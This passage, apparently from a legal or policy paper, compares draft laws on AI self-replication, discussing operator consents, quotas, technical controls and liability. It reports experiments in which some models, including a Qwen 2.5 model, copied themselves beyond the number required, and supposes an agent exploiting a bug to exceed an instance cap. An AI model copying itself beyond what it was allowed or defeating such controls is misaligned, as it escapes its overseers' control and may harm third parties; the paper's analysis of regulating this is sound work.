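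Those copies would not breach Draft B, because the instruction was not a technical control. They would breach Draft A, because an instruction not to use the machines can hardly count as approval. So for an operator that wants to stop copying, a rule in the agent's prompt has legal value only under Draft A.

The best reply is that operators should install real barriers, for example by removing an agent's permission to start instances or setting a quota that the agent cannot change. These measures would have limited every model in the experiment, whether or not it followed instructions. Draft B also shares the code-based reading's advantage of clear notice.

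But operators may have little reason to pay for technical barriers, since much of the benefit goes to strangers whom an escaped copy might harm. An operator could even avoid breaching Draft B by installing none. A law based on this draft would therefore need a separate duty to install them.

The words "meant to prevent the copying" would also cause disputes. Suppose a finance manager caps an account at ten instances to save money, and an agent exploits a bug to start an eleventh. The agent's user could argue that the cap was meant to prevent overspending, not copying. A court would then have to decide whose purpose counted, much as it would under the intended-function test from *Morris*. Drafters could avoid this by covering any control that limits copying, whatever its purpose.

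Draft B might work better as a more serious offense within a broader law. The CFAA has heavier penalties for some kinds of unauthorized access. A replication law could similarly impose a modest penalty for exceeding a recorded limit and a heavier one for deliberately defeating a control.

### Draft C and blanket consents

Draft C handles the scaling experiment better than the other drafts. If an operator had consented to exactly as many copies as the task required, Claude Sonnet 4 would have stayed within that limit in all ten ordinary trials, and the larger Qwen 2.5 model would have exceeded it in all ten. An operator that knew about Qwen's record and ran it without a quota would probably be reckless, while one whose normally restrained agent suddenly made an extra copy might not be.

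The draft would also permit the Fudan research with little extra work from the researchers. The instruction already specified one new instance in an allocated container, each trial had a time limit, and the researchers removed the containers afterwards. To comply, they would have needed to record these limits beforehand, with an expiry date and the operator's name. An inspector could then check whether a copy remained after the expiry date, though the record alone would not make the experiment safer.

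The main objection is the burden of compliance. An operator would have to track running instances, stored weights and backups at every location it used, and keep the records accurate as machines failed. Engineers might delay an urgent repair because the consent did not list the only data center with spare capacity. A hobbyist running a downloaded model would also have to prepare a consent if the model might copy itself.

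One consent can cover a whole service, and software can enforce most of its terms. A scaling program already needs a limit on how many instances it may start, and a backup system can delete files after a set period. For nightly backups kept for 30 days, the consent might allow 30 stored copies at one location. An emergency provision could let the operator add a location for a few hours, as long as it recorded the change before copying anything there.

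Sparing the hobbyist would be harder. An exemption for small models could cover some that can copy themselves, since the 14-billion-parameter model in the Fudan study did so in three of ten trials. Lawmakers might instead provide a standard consent for copying on one person's computer, with a low limit on copies and a ban on sending them elsewhere.

Contracts could also leave the duty with a business that has little control over the system. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major AI provider's updated terms, which make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A provider might similarly require customers to name themselves as operators under Draft C, even if only the provider could see or stop the copies. To prevent this, the law could define the operator as whoever controls where the system runs and can shut it down, whatever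 the contract says. If two companies share that control, each could have the duty for the part it controls.

Draft C also allows consents so broad that they limit almost nothing. An operator could consent to a million copies, on any machine it uses, for the next ten years. That consent would state the number, place, duration and expiry, as the draft requires. The recklessness test would not help, because a copy within the consent breaks no rule, however carelessly the operator chose the limits.

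A legislature could reject any consent that allows more copies than a task reasonably needs. This would catch the million-copy consent, but operators and courts would then argue about reasonable need, particularly for services with unpredictable demand. Fixed ceilings would be easier to follow. For example, the law might limit consents to 90 days and to locations where the operator can shut copies down, and require a license for anything beyond those limits.

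A fixed cap on the number of copies would be less useful than limits on location and duration, because a large service may need thousands of copies and a small one only two. A cap would also not address the greater danger, since a thousand copies in a building where staff can turn them off may pose less risk than one copy on a machine nobody can reach. The law could therefore leave the number to the operator and set stricter limits on where and how long copies run.
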